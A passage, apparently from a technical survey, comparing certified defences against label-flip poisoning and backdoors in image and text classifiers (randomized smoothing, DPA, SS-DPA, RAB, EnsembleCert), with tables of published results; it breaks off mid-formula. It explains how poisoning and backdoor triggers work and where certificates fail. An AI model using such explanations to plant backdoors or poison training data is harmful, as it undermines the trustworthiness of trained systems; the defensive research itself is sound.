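Suppose that there are two classes, that q = 0.4 and that all N = 1,000 networks predict the same class. If the true vote share were p, a unanimous result would have probability p^1,000. Allowing a 0.1% chance of error, the defender can rule out any p for which this is below 0.001, which leaves

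p ≥ 0.001^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.9931.

The KL formula then certifies 22 flips. If all 1,000 DPA models agree, DPA certifies 500 flips for the class that wins ties and 499 for any other class, with no chance of error.

The gap widens as the number of models grows:

| Models, all in agreement | Smoothing by sampling, q = 0.4 | DPA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 flips | 49 or 50 |
| 1,000 | 22 flips | 499 or 500 |
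| 10,000 | 36 flips | 4,999 or 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 50 flips | 49,999 or 50,000 |

DPA counts the votes of all 1,000 of its models, whereas randomized smoothing estimates the vote from a sample of networks. Even if 1,000 sampled networks all agree, up to about 0.7% of the total vote could still go to the other class. Sampling ten times as many networks reduces this bound by a factor of ten, which adds about 14 certified flips. Certifying 499 flips this way would take about 4 × 10³⁶ networks. The formula for linear models does not have this limitation, because it can prove that the losing share is tiny without sampling.

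Some of the gap comes from the KL formula. The tight bound certifies 37 flips from the same 1,000 networks, but certifying 499 would still take more than 10¹⁹ networks.

The choice of noise rate matters much more. At q = 0.479, the KL formula would certify 509 flips if all 1,000 networks still agreed. Assuming equal agreement at q = 0.4 is unfair to smoothing, because each smoothed network then has much more information than a DPA model. By Shannon's measure, labels flipped at that rate carry about as much information as a clean 2.9% of the labels, while each of 1,000 DPA models gets only 0.1%. At q = 0.479, the smoothing figure falls to about 0.13%, so a unanimous vote should be about equally hard to reach with either method, provided that the networks can learn when almost half their labels are wrong. The comparison also assumes two classes. With ten classes and q = 0.4, 1,000 unanimous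 networks would certify only one flip.

With a unanimous vote of 1,000 models, the two methods can certify similar numbers of flips, but training the smoothed networks takes far more computation because each one uses all n examples. Judging by the DPA training times on CIFAR-10 at k = 50 and k = 250, one Network-in-Network would take about an hour to train on all 50,000 images. A thousand of them would take about 40 days on one GPU, compared with five hours for 1,000 DPA networks.

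The radius of 22 flips is calculated by allowing a 0.1% chance of error for each prediction separately. If the defender instead wants at most a 0.1% chance of even one wrong certificate among 10,000 test images, as Jia and colleagues do for bagging, the radius falls to 17 flips at q = 0.4.

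## Which models and attacks does each method cover?

DPA works with any deterministic learning algorithm, from deep networks to decision trees. Randomized smoothing also works with any learner in principle, but it requires training many models on noisy labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues' Algorithm 1 avoids this repeated training, but it works only for models whose score is a weighted sum of the labels with fixed weights.

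Unlike DPA, smoothing by sampling doesn't require deterministic training. The vote averages over random seeds and hardware rounding as further sources of noise, and the proof still holds if these sources don't depend on the labels. But the defender must accept a chance of error and sometimes gets no prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues' sampling procedure abstains if the sampled votes don't establish which class has the majority.

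### Scores that are linear in the labels

Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe smoothing as limited to linear classifiers. For the sampling-free form, though, the score only has to be linear in the labels, and the boundary between classes can be curved. This follows from the ridge weights, which have two equivalent forms:

α = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹h = (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Xh.

In the second form, XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of training examples, and Xh contains the inner product of each training example with the test input. Kernel ridge regression replaces these inner products with another measure of similarity, called a kernel. If Q is the table of similarities between training examples and s lists their similarities to the test input, the weights are

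α = (Q + λI)⁻¹s.

No labels appear here either. With a fixed kernel and penalty, the Chernoff bound and the certificate therefore work exactly as before.

The main obstacle is memory, because Q has n² entries. For CIFAR-10 in double precision, Q takes up 20 GB, compared with 51 MB for the matrix M in the linear version. Mohgaonkar and colleagues trained kernel regression on an undivided dataset only for MNIST 1 versus 7, where Q takes up about 1.4 GB. A nearest-neighbour classifier also qualifies if its weights depend only on the distances between inputs.

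Gradient descent doesn't by itself break the linearity. With squared error, each step changes the coefficients w of a linear model to

w − ηXᵀ(Xw − y),

where η is the step size. If w starts at zero, it is a fixed matrix times the labels after one step, and every later step preserves this form. A linear model trained for a fixed number of steps therefore qualifies.

A classification loss makes the effect of one label depend on the others. Logistic regression puts each score in Xw through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, and from the second training step on, those scores already depend on the labels. In a logistic regression with ten labels and only a constant feature, raising the number of 1s from five to six increases the score by 0.41, while going from eight to nine increases it by 0.81. With least squares, both flips raise the score by 0.1.

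A deep network's score is usually nonlinear in the training labels, even when the network is trained with squared error. The hidden layers and the final layer both learn from the labels, so the score multiplies label-dependent features by label-dependent coefficients. This leaves no fixed list α of label weights to use in the Chernoff bound.

There are exceptions in extreme cases. A support vector machine is a classifier that normally gives most weight to examples near the boundary between classes, so the weights depend on the labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that this dependence disappears with strong enough regularisation. They also use the fact that extremely wide networks trained with squared error behave like kernel regression.

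### Where the features come from

Both label-flip guarantees assume that the attacker can't alter the training inputs and that the suspect labels didn't influence the features. The experiments met the second condition in different ways.

| Data | Method | Source of features | Labels the defender must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 versus 7 | Smoothing | Network trained on the other eight digits | Those of the other digits |
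| MNIST 1 versus 7 | SS-DPA | Two clusters of raw images | None |
| Dogfish | Smoothing | Network trained on ImageNet without dogs and fish | Those of the other ImageNet classes |
| MNIST | Smoothing | Independent component analysis | None |
| MNIST | SS-DPA | RotNet | None |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | SimCLR | None |
| IMDB film reviews | Smoothing | Word2Vec | None |

For MNIST, Rosenfeld and colleagues used 30 components from independent component analysis (ICA), which describes each image as a mixture of statistically independent patterns. Levine and Feizi used RotNet, a deep network that probably gives much better features, so comparing the two methods on MNIST partly compares ICA with RotNet. The comparison is fairer on CIFAR-10 because both methods used SimCLR, although Rosenfeld and colleagues compressed the features to 128 numbers and Levine and Feizi did not.

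Rosenfeld and colleagues also tried label-free features on Dogfish. The dataset has only 1,800 training images, so they considered deep unsupervised learning impractical and learned features from small image patches instead. For the film reviews, they averaged the Word2Vec vectors of all the words in each review. Word2Vec represents each word as a list of numbers, learned here from Google News text. With q = 0.01, the classifier was 79.11% accurate without an attack, and they expect better text features to improve the results significantly.

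The proofs allow newer features, but published results don't always use them. In their 2026 experiments, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used the RotNet and SimCLR networks that Levine and Feizi had trained. Reusing these networks makes it easier to isolate the effect of the new certificates, but it doesn't show how much a current pretrained network would improve the results.

### Pretrained networks that learned from the suspect labels

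A public pretrained network can invalidate both certificates if an attacker could change the labels it was trained on. In SS-DPA, all k models share the network's features, so a flipped label that changes the network can change every vote. A lead of 600 votes to 220 would otherwise certify 190 flips, but it certifies none against an attacker who can change the pretraining labels. In smoothed least squares, the same flip changes the weights of all the training labels. The proof then no longer holds, because it requires comparing one fixed function under two noise distributions.

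Rosenfeld and colleagues warn that learning features from poisoned labels could degrade performance. They state that their certificates remain valid for arbitrary features, but this is true only if the features stay fixed while the labels change. If the attacker has already corrupted the pretraining labels, the certificate still covers flips in the labels used for the final classifier. However, it guarantees only the prediction that clean labels would give with the corrupted features, which may differ from the prediction without any attack.

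The certificates hold in full if the attacker could not change the labels used in pretraining. For example, if a network learned from a clean public copy of a dataset and the attacker can alter only the defender's own copy, the features are the same with or without the attack. This condition is hard to check for a network trained on text or captioned images from the web, because that data may include labels, such as a star rating beside a film review or a caption that names the object in a photograph.

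Choosing among several clean networks by their accuracy on the suspect labels, or tuning any other shared setting on those labels, causes the same problem.

### Attacks on the training inputs

The label-flip certificates don't cover an attacker who can edit, insert or remove training inputs. The table shows what each certificate covers.

| The attacker may | Smoothed least squares | SS-DPA | DPA |
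|---|---|---|---|
| Flip labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insert or remove examples | No | No | Yes |
| Replace examples | No | No | Yes, counted as two changes |
| Alter the test input | No | No | No |

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their defence also covers clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters training images but leaves their labels correct. They argue that changing an image until it no longer fits its label is equivalent to changing the label. Their proof does not support this, because changing an image also changes the weights of the other examples.

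In the earlier example with 101 equally weighted labels, the vote withstands 50 flips, but changing the feature of one training example can reverse the prediction. The weights are equal when every training example and the test input have a single feature equal to 1 and there is no penalty. If the attacker changes one training example's feature to −1,000 and leaves the labels alone, the score drops from 1 to about −0.001 and the prediction becomes class 0. Limiting the size of the features would reduce the damage, but the label-flip certificate includes no such limit.

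DPA does cover these attacks, and a replaced image counts as one removal and one insertion. The next table compares the best median results that Levine and Feizi report for DPA and SS-DPA.

| Data | DPA: insertions or removals | Accuracy of the vote | SS-DPA: label flips | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 509 (k = 3,000) | 93.36% | 645 (k = 3,000) | 93.90% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 20 (k = 50) | 89.20% | 176 (k = 400) | 95.80% |
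| CIFAR-10 | 9 (k = 50) | 70.16% | 392 (k = 1,000) | 89.02% |

DPA's median corresponds to 254 replaced images on MNIST and only four on CIFAR-10. Dropping the assumption that the inputs can be trusted therefore lowers the median by only about a fifth on MNIST, but by a factor of more than 40 on CIFAR-10.

The difference depends on how well a network can learn from a few images without shared features. On MNIST with k = 3,000, training from scratch lowers the models' average accuracy by only 8 percentage points, to 49.54%. On CIFAR-10 with k = 1,000, the drop is more than 50 points.

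A defender may be able to recover much of this loss by using plain DPA with a feature network trained on separate, trusted images. SimCLR is unsafe under general poisoning if it learns from images that the attacker can alter. If the trusted network's features were as good as those in SS-DPA, the votes would resemble those of SS-DPA with hashing, which had a median of 387 on CIFAR-10. That median would then apply to inserted and removed images as well as flipped labels.

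### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern called a trigger to some training images and usually gives them a chosen label. The attacker later adds the same trigger to a test image, hoping that the model will assign it that label. The attack changes both the training data and the test input.

A DPA certificate for an image with a trigger guarantees that a model trained on clean data would have made the same prediction for that image, trigger included. Wang and Feizi therefore say that DPA protects against backdoors only if the trigger would fail against such a model. A small coloured square probably would fail, but a pattern optimised to fool ordinary classifiers may work without any poisoning, and the certificate doesn't rule that out.

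Smoothing can address triggers if the defender adds noise to the training inputs, with or without adding it to the labels. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) showed that this is possible in theory but found that existing noise-based methods had "limited effectiveness" against backdoors.

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) developed a fuller version in *RAB*. The defender trains many models, each on a copy of the training images with random noise added, and takes a vote. The certificate holds up to a limit on the combined size of all the changes to the training images, measured as the square root of the sum of their squared pixel changes. If the attacker adds a trigger of size s to r images, the combined size is s√r. As in DPA, the guarantee compares two predictions for a test image that already carries the trigger. *RAB* defines the comparison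 dataset without the triggers but with the labels that the attacker assigned, so the certificate does not cover label changes.

Levine and Feizi criticised the 2020 version because its certificates were small. On MNIST 1 versus 7, the largest certificate covered changes with a combined size of 2 pixels. If one pixel means a full change from black to white, this covers a one-pixel trigger in only three training images. If the changes are spread evenly over all 13,007 images, each pixel can change by about 0.06% of its range, well below one grey level. DPA's certificates cover attacks that replace whole images, but DPA can't certify anything if the attacker alters every image.

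Weber and colleagues note that their method requires many training runs for deep networks and that its certificates cover only triggers of limited size. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, they found an exact method that needs no sampling, much as Rosenfeld and colleagues did for least squares.

### Certifying changes to the test input as well

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines DPA with noise on the test input. The defender trains k models as usual, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the test image, and counts all the models' votes on those copies. Inserting or removing r training examples affects at most r of the k models. The noise limits how much a change to the test image can shift the votes of the unaffected models.

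Suppose the winning class has a share p of these votes, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the attacker changes the test image by a distance of s. The theorem then implies that the winner keeps at least

(1 − r/k) Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p)/(1 − r/k)) − s/σ)

of the votes, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With two classes, the prediction is safe while this is above one half. For k = 100 and p = 0.95, the limits are:

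| Training examples inserted or removed | Largest change to the test image |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64σ |
| 10 | 1.45σ |
| 30 | 0.90σ |
| 45 | 0 |

The last row matches the ordinary DPA certificate, since half of a 90-vote lead is 45. Up to 10 changes to the training data barely reduce the protection at test time. The defender must estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of error. Sampling doesn't require training more models.

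The same work also certifies deep networks trained with DP-SGD, a form of gradient descent that limits each example's effect on a training step and adds noise to the update. This applies smoothing to ordinary network training with a classification loss. The method still requires training many models to estimate the vote, and the added noise can lower accuracy. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10.

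Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024), in *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, point out that defences like DPA remain vulnerable to a change in even one feature of the test input. They divide the features, rather than the training examples, among the models. For images, each model uses its own set of pixels, both in training and at prediction. An attacker who controls one pixel can affect only one model, even by altering that pixel in every training image and in the test image. As in DPA, the certificate is half the winning class's lead in votes, after allowing for ties.

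The median certificate was 12 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10. The best earlier methods reached 10 on both datasets and covered only changes to the test image. But each model trains on all the labels, so a single flipped label can affect every vote, and the main guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't change any labels.

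## Which method certifies more label flips on the same data?

SS-DPA certifies more label flips than smoothing in all three published comparisons, on CIFAR-10, MNIST and MNIST 1 versus 7. But Levine and Feizi took the smoothing results from Rosenfeld and colleagues' paper, and the two teams used different features and classifiers. These differences and the loose KL formula explain much of SS-DPA's lead.

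### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is the fairest of the three tests because both teams learned their features with SimCLR. The table shows certified accuracy for smoothing at its best noise rate, q = 0.012, and for SS-DPA at three values of k, the number of parts. The entries for SS-DPA under attack follow from its medians and from the limit of k/2 on the flips it can certify.

| Labels flipped | Smoothing | SS-DPA, k = 50 | SS-DPA, k = 250 | SS-DPA, k = 1,000 |
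|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 72% | 90.89% | 90.33% | 89.02% |
| 100 | 62.34% | 0% | at least 50% | at least 50% |
| 200 | 44.93% | 0% | 0% | at least 50% |
| 300 | 25.20% | 0% | 0% | at least 50% |
| 400 | 12.01% | 0% | 0% | just under 50% |

Smoothing certifies a median of 175 label flips, compared with 25, 124 and 392 for the three SS-DPA ensembles. Both papers count misclassified images as failures, so the medians can be compared.

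Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute the 175 flips to a noise rate of q = 0.12, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 0.012. In their table, certified accuracy at q = 0.1 is 53.84% at 100 flips and 30.19% at 200, which puts the median near 116 flips. At q = 0.012, linear interpolation between the same two columns gives a median of about 171. Their statement that smoothing beats random guessing up to 427 flips also fits only q = 0.012, because certified accuracy at the other noise rates in the table falls below 10% before 400 flips.

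With 1,000 parts, SS-DPA is clearly ahead at 200 flips or more. With 50 parts, it is also ahead against very small attacks. Its individual models are right 89.06% of the time on average, which implies that at least 77% of test images are classified correctly and certified against one flip, while smoothing certifies 71.80%. The summary figures don't settle which method is ahead at 100 flips, but smoothing could lead only if the 1,000-part ensemble lost most of its accuracy early and then declined very slowly.

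Part of the gap in the medians comes from accuracy rather than robustness. Smoothing starts at about 72% accuracy, so it reaches 50% after losing 22 points, while SS-DPA with 1,000 parts can lose 39 points. Among correctly classified images, smoothing's median rises to about 245 flips. SS-DPA's median also rises, but it can't exceed 500.

The low starting accuracy probably has little to do with smoothing. As explained earlier, the multi-class algorithm predicts the same class as ridge regression without noise when the penalty is fixed. This classifier, trained on all 50,000 labels, is less accurate than the average SS-DPA model trained on 50 labels, which reaches 75.83%. This is most likely because Rosenfeld and colleagues compressed their features and Levine and Feizi did not. The ridge penalty may also have lowered accuracy.

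Smoothing's results are also lower because Rosenfeld and colleagues used the KL formula for ten classes, and it certifies only about half as many flips as the tight bound. The reason for this difference also applies at low noise rates and with ten classes, so the tight bound should raise the CIFAR-10 median from 175 to roughly 350. SS-DPA's 392 would still be slightly higher. Among correctly classified images, smoothing would reach about 490 flips and might well certify more than SS-DPA. Neither paper reports such a calculation.

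### MNIST

The published gap is wider on the full ten-digit MNIST dataset, where smoothing certifies at most 57.13% of test images against one label flip and 42.92% against 200.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, q = 0.0125 | about 57% | about 123 |
| SS-DPA, k = 1,200 | 95.62% | 485 |
| SS-DPA, k = 3,000 | 93.90% | 645 |

Levine and Feizi report smoothing's median only as less than 200 flips. The figure of 123 is a linear interpolation between the certified accuracies at 100 flips (52.12%) and 200 flips (42.92%).

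A classifier that starts at 57% accuracy can lose only seven points before it reaches 50%, so the median mostly reflects its low accuracy. Among correctly classified images, smoothing's median is about 355 flips at q = 0.0125 and 385 at q = 0.05. On this measure, SS-DPA's lead shrinks from a factor of about five to less than two. The tight bound could remove most of the remaining lead.

Much of the accuracy gap comes from the features. The 30 ICA components are weighted sums of an image's pixels, so a linear classifier on top of them is still linear in the pixels and can't use any detail that the sums leave out. RotNet's convolutional layers don't have this limitation. Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves point to the lack of fine-tuned features on this dataset. For MNIST 1 versus 7, they could train a network on the other eight digits, but this dataset left no other digits to train on.

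Plain DPA helps separate the effect of RotNet from that of deep networks in general, because it uses no label-free features and its certificates also hold for label flips. On MNIST, it certifies a median of 448 flips with 1,200 parts (95.85% clean accuracy) and 509 with 3,000 parts (93.36%). RotNet adds only 37 flips to the first median and 136 to the second. Even without RotNet, convolutional networks trained from scratch on 20 to 50 digits each beat the published smoothing result by a wide margin.

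Part of SS-DPA's advantage on MNIST comes from the method itself, because the defender can use convolutional networks as base classifiers, whereas the sampling-free form of smoothing needs a score that is linear in the labels. Smoothing could also use RotNet features, but neither paper tested that combination.

On CIFAR-10 the same check gives the opposite result. Without SimCLR, DPA's best median is 9 flips, far below smoothing's 175 with SimCLR.

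### Two clusters for two digits

The largest gap is on MNIST 1 versus 7. The best noise rate for smoothing depends on the size of the attack, so the table gives the best published result for each size.

| Labels flipped | Smoothing, best noise rate | SS-DPA with two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.99% (q = 0.3) | 95.5% |
| 500 | 74.70% (q = 0.3) | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 66.74% (q = 0.475) | 95.5% |
| 2,000 | 63.78% (q = 0.475) | 95.5% |
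| 5,952 | not reported | 95.5% |

No single smoothed classifier achieves all the results in the middle column, whereas the SS-DPA results all belong to one classifier.

Levine and Feizi formed the two clusters with 2-means, an algorithm that tries to place two centres so that each image's pixels differ little from those of the nearer centre. The labels are then needed only to determine which cluster holds the 1s.

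Each of the 13,007 labels counts as one vote on that question. Every test prediction depends on the same vote, so every test image has the same certified radius, including the 4.5% that the classifier gets wrong.

If a share s of the n labels supports the winning answer, the attacker must reverse enough votes to bring that share down to one half. The radius is therefore about

r = n(s − ½).

On MNIST 1 versus 7, s is 95.8%, which gives 5,952 flips. Clean accuracy is also close to s, because a test image is correct when it lies in the cluster that matches its digit. With less tidy clusters, both would fall:

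| Labels that match the clusters | Certified radius | Approximate clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95.8% | 5,952 | 96% |
| 90% | 5,202 | 90% |
| 75% | 3,251 | 75% |
| 65.4% | 2,003 | 65% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |

Even if the clusters matched only 65.4% of the labels, this method would slightly beat the best published smoothing result at 2,000 flips. But 2-means doesn't ensure that the clusters match the classes. If they had separated upright digits from slanted ones, the labels would have split almost evenly and the certificate would have been close to zero. For photographs, clusters of raw pixels would probably reflect the background or lighting more than the object.

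The method also relies on having only two classes. If one cluster holds the 1s, the other must hold the 7s, so every label counts towards every prediction. With ten clusters, a label is direct evidence only of its own cluster's class, and about nine-tenths of the labels would provide little information about any given test image.

How the two classifiers use labels matters more to SS-DPA's lead here than their features do. The cluster rule gives every label the same small influence on every prediction. Ridge regression on 50 features can fit finer distinctions, but some labels then have much more influence than others on a given test image, and an attacker can flip those first. Better features can't explain the lead, because the smoothed classifier used a convolutional network trained on labelled digits, while the clusters used raw pixels.

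Smoothing can also certify the cluster rule, because the share of labels on each side is a sum of the labels with fixed weights. At q = 0.001, the Chernoff bound and the KL formula would certify about 2,360 flips for every test image, and the tight bound about 4,700. This would raise smoothing's certified accuracy at 2,000 flips from 63.78% to 95.5%. Most of the published gap at that attack size therefore comes from the choice of classifier, although counting votes still certifies more flips than smoothing.

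### Datasets with results for only one method

Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested smoothing on Dogfish and on IMDB, which has 25,000 film reviews for training, each labelled positive or negative. Levine and Feizi tested SS-DPA on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

Dogfish has only 1,800 training labels, and smoothing does well on it. At q = 0.0001, it certifies these shares of test images:

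| Labels flipped | Share of training labels | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 89.50% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 86.67% |
| 25 | 1.4% | 80.83% |
| 50 | 2.8% | 71.50% |
| 100 | 5.6% | 51.67% |
| 150 | 8.3% | 32.67% |

The median is about 104 flips, or 5.8% of the labels. At 23 flips, enough to change more than 99% of an undefended network's predictions, 81.3% of test images are still certified to be classified correctly. These results rely on features from a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network trained on the labels of other ImageNet classes.

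In the Dogfish table, the certified accuracy of 93.67% for one flip at q = 0.05 looks wrong. Accuracy at that noise rate falls to 78.33% for ten flips, while at every other noise rate it falls by at most five points over the same range. The undefended network's accuracy under one flip is also 93.67%, so Rosenfeld and colleagues may have copied the figure from that row by mistake.

On the film reviews, the certificates are much smaller in proportion to the dataset. At q = 0.1, certified accuracy falls from 75.85% at one flip to 58.06% at 50 and 47.88% at 100. The median certificate is about 90 flips, or 0.4% of the labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute the small certificates to the averaged word vectors, because most words in a review have nothing to do with whether the reviewer liked the film.

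The results at lower noise rates are less reliable because they appear to come from very few reviews. All seven certified accuracies at q = 0.01 correspond to whole numbers of reviews out of 102. At q = 0.025 they fit a sample of 143, and at q = 0.05 a sample of 262, although the test set contains 25,000 reviews. The high-precision arithmetic that low noise rates require may have been too slow for the full test set. The samples were probably not random. Clean accuracy is about 79% at every noise rate, but certified accuracy at one flip is only 59% to 64% in these three rows, a larger gap than chance would produce. The table is therefore weak evidence that less noise certifies more reviews.

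The traffic-sign dataset has 39,209 training images in 43 classes. SS-DPA with SimCLR features keeps almost all of its accuracy as the number of parts grows:

| k | Labels per part | Base accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 784 | 96.35% | 97.09% | 25 |
| 100 | 392 | 94.96% | 96.76% | 50 |
| 200 | 196 | 91.54% | 96.34% | 99 |
| 400 | 98 | 83.60% | 95.80% | 176 |

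At k = 400, each model has only two or three labels per class on average, yet the median certificate is still 88% of the largest possible. Dividing the labels among more models would therefore probably certify more flips, but Levine and Feizi did not test more than 400.

### Attacks larger than half the number of parts

SS-DPA cannot certify more than k/2 flips, however accurate its models are. Smoothing has no such fixed limit, so it does better against any attack of more than k/2 flips, as long as its own certified accuracy is still useful at that size. The next table shows where this happens on CIFAR-10. The third column interpolates between Rosenfeld and colleagues' results, and the last assumes that the tight bound doubles every radius.

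| k | SS-DPA's ceiling | Smoothing at that point, published | Smoothing with the tight bound, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 flips | 70% | 71% |
| 250 | 125 flips | 58% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 500 flips | below 10% | 35% |

Against an attack of 126 flips, smoothing certifies about 58% of test images and SS-DPA with 250 parts certifies none. But a defender who expects attacks of that size can use 1,000 parts instead, which lowers clean accuracy by only 1.3 points. SS-DPA then certifies more images than smoothing until smoothing's published certified accuracy is no better than the 10% achieved by always predicting the same class.

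With the tight bound, smoothing would probably overtake the 1,000-part ensemble between 400 and 500 flips. Beyond 500 flips, smoothing would certify about a third of test images and the ensemble none, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues also point out. Levine and Feizi did not test more than 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, so the ensemble might also improve with more parts.

### Small datasets

On a small dataset, the defender can't add parts so freely. To reach a median of R flips, SS-DPA needs at least 2R parts, so each model can have at most n/(2R) labels. Putting smoothing's median in place of R gives the largest number of labels per model with which SS-DPA could match it:

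| Data | Smoothing's median | Most labels per model |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 123 | 243 |
| CIFAR-10 | 175 | 142 |
| IMDB | about 90 | 138 |
| Dogfish | about 104 | 8 |

The CIFAR-10 row matches the experiments, where SS-DPA does worse than smoothing with 200 labels per model and better with 50. Dogfish is much more demanding. Each model could have at most eight labels, and with eight the vote would have to be nearly unanimous for half the test images. With five labels per model, there would be 360 parts, and about 79% of the models would have to classify the median image correctly.

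A small dataset favours smoothing only if each model needs more than a handful of labels to predict accurately. On Dogfish, a handful may be enough with features from a network trained on ImageNet, since the models only have to tell dogs from fish. We can't tell from the published figures, because neither paper ran SS-DPA on Dogfish. With one label per model, as in the two-cluster experiment, the ceiling on certified flips is half of all the labels, which is too high to matter in practice.

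### Weak features

Adding parts increases SS-DPA's certificate only if the winner's lead, as a share of the votes, falls more slowly than the number of labels per model. Without label-free features, the lead can fall faster. On the traffic signs, plain DPA certifies a median of 20 flips with 50 parts but only 4 with 100. Halving each model's data cut the median lead from about 80% of the votes to about 8%, and base accuracy fell from 73.94% to 35.64%. Levine and Feizi also tried histogram equalisation, a simple preprocessing step that evens out the brightness of the images. At 50 parts, it raised base accuracy from 73.94% to 80.98% and the median certificate from 20 flips to 23. They report a larger improvement at 100 parts, probably because a smaller training set is more likely to show some signs in only one kind of light.

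Weak features probably hurt SS-DPA more than smoothing, because each SS-DPA model learns from a small share of the labels while smoothing's ridge regression uses all of them. But neither paper tested both methods on the same weak features. Smoothing's results on the film reviews are poor, so weak features don't necessarily make it the better choice.

The lethal dose conjecture, if it holds, would also limit how much smoothing could gain. Wang and colleagues prove it for an extreme case in which the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so a learner can only memorise them. With m distinct inputs, poisoning a share of the training set on the order of 1/m defeats every defence. But their attacker can insert and remove examples, so the limit doesn't directly apply to label flips.

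### Many classes

The number of classes limits every certificate, even with perfect features. Suppose a training set contains equally many images of cats and dogs, and an attacker relabels half the cats as dogs and half the dogs as cats. The resulting labels differ from the correct labels on half the images, and from fully swapped labels on the other half. A method that treats class names alike must make opposite predictions for the correct and fully swapped labels. It can't certify both predictions against that many flips, because both certificates would then cover the half-swapped labels. The certified radius must therefore be smaller than the number of images in one class.

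Wang and colleagues prove a limit of the same order for general poisoning in an idealised task where each of K classes forms one perfect cluster. In this task, the largest share of poisoned examples that any defence can withstand shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

Expressing the certificates as a share of an average class makes datasets with different numbers of classes easier to compare.

| Data | Classes | Method | Median certified robustness | Share of an average class |
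|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 versus 7 | 2 | SS-DPA, two clusters | 5,952 | 92% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | SS-DPA | 176 | 19% |
| Dogfish | 2 | Smoothing | about 104 | 12% |
| MNIST | 10 | SS-DPA | 645 | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | SS-DPA | 392 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Smoothing | 175 | 3.5% |
| MNIST | 10 | Smoothing | about 123 | 2% |
| IMDB | 2 | Smoothing | about 90 | 0.7% |

Levine and Feizi make the same point about the traffic signs, where their certificate of 176 flips is less than half the one for CIFAR-10 but covers a much larger share of each class. SS-DPA can therefore handle dozens of classes when the features are good.

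Rosenfeld and colleagues never tested smoothing on more than ten classes, but their formula suggests that extra classes would reduce the certified radius relatively little at low noise rates. At q = 0.012 and a given vote share, going from two classes to ten reduces the radius by about 34%, and going from ten to 43 reduces it by a further 19%. The reduction is far greater at high noise rates, as in the earlier example at q = 0.4. A defender with many classes would therefore need low noise, and the vote share would depend on how well a single linear classifier can separate all the classes.

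## How much robustness does counting votes miss?

DPA assumes that one flipped label is enough to change a model's vote, so an ensemble of ten models can never certify more than five flips. EnsembleCert, a method by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, instead calculates how many flips each model needs before it changes its vote. They found that an ensemble of ten classifiers on CIFAR-10 can withstand a median of 219 flips. With 1,000 classifiers of the same kind, the calculation gave no improvement over counting votes.

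### The attacker's cheapest plan

EnsembleCert starts from a table of costs. For each model and each class, the cost is the smallest number of labels that an attacker must flip in that model's part to make it predict that class. The parts share no labels, so the cost of an attack on several models is the sum of their separate costs. Here is an example with five models and three classes:

| Model | Current vote | Flips to reach A | Flips to reach B | Flips to reach C |
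|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | B | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | C | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Class A gets three votes, two other classes get one each, and ties go to A. DPA halves the two-vote gap and certifies that the prediction will not change if one training label is flipped.

To overtake A, class B has to close the gap of two votes and gain one more. Moving a model from A to B narrows the gap by two, while moving one from A to C or from C to B narrows it by one. The attack with the fewest flips uses four to move model 1 from A to B and two to move model 5 from C to B, so B wins by three votes to two. For C to overtake A, the attacker needs at least nine flips, five to move model 2 to C and four to move model 1 to B. The attacker therefore needs at least six flips, and the certified radius is 5.

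After the nine-flip plan, C is ahead of A but level with B, which wins the tie. EnsembleCert can ignore this complication because an attack that makes some other class win also counts as a plan for that class, so the search over all rivals already includes it. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that it is enough to find the fewest flips each rival needs to overtake the current winner, and then take the minimum.

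The defender also needs to know how many label flips it takes to change the vote of each model that didn't vote for the winner. If the defender considered only attacks on models 1, 2 and 3, the smallest successful attack would seem to need nine flips. The certificate would then be 8, which is wrong because six flips are enough.

Finding the fewest label flips that close the gap, with at most one change per model, is a multiple-choice knapsack problem. The usual solution adds one model at a time and records the fewest flips needed for each possible reduction in the gap. The gap is at most k votes, so this takes on the order of k² steps for each rival class. If every change takes one flip, the result is the ordinary DPA certificate.

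The ensemble's certificate is exact if we know exactly how many label flips it takes to change each base classifier's vote. If we only have lower bounds on those numbers, the certificate is still valid but may be too small.

### How many flips change one model?

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) gave the first exact answer for neural networks, using a method called LabelCert. The method relies on the result that, with a suitable loss, training an infinitely wide network gives the same predictions as training a support vector machine. This support vector machine measures the similarity of two inputs with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which compares how small changes to the network's weights would affect its outputs for each.

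With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the machine's score for a test input is

α₁y₁Q₁ + … + αₙyₙQₙ,

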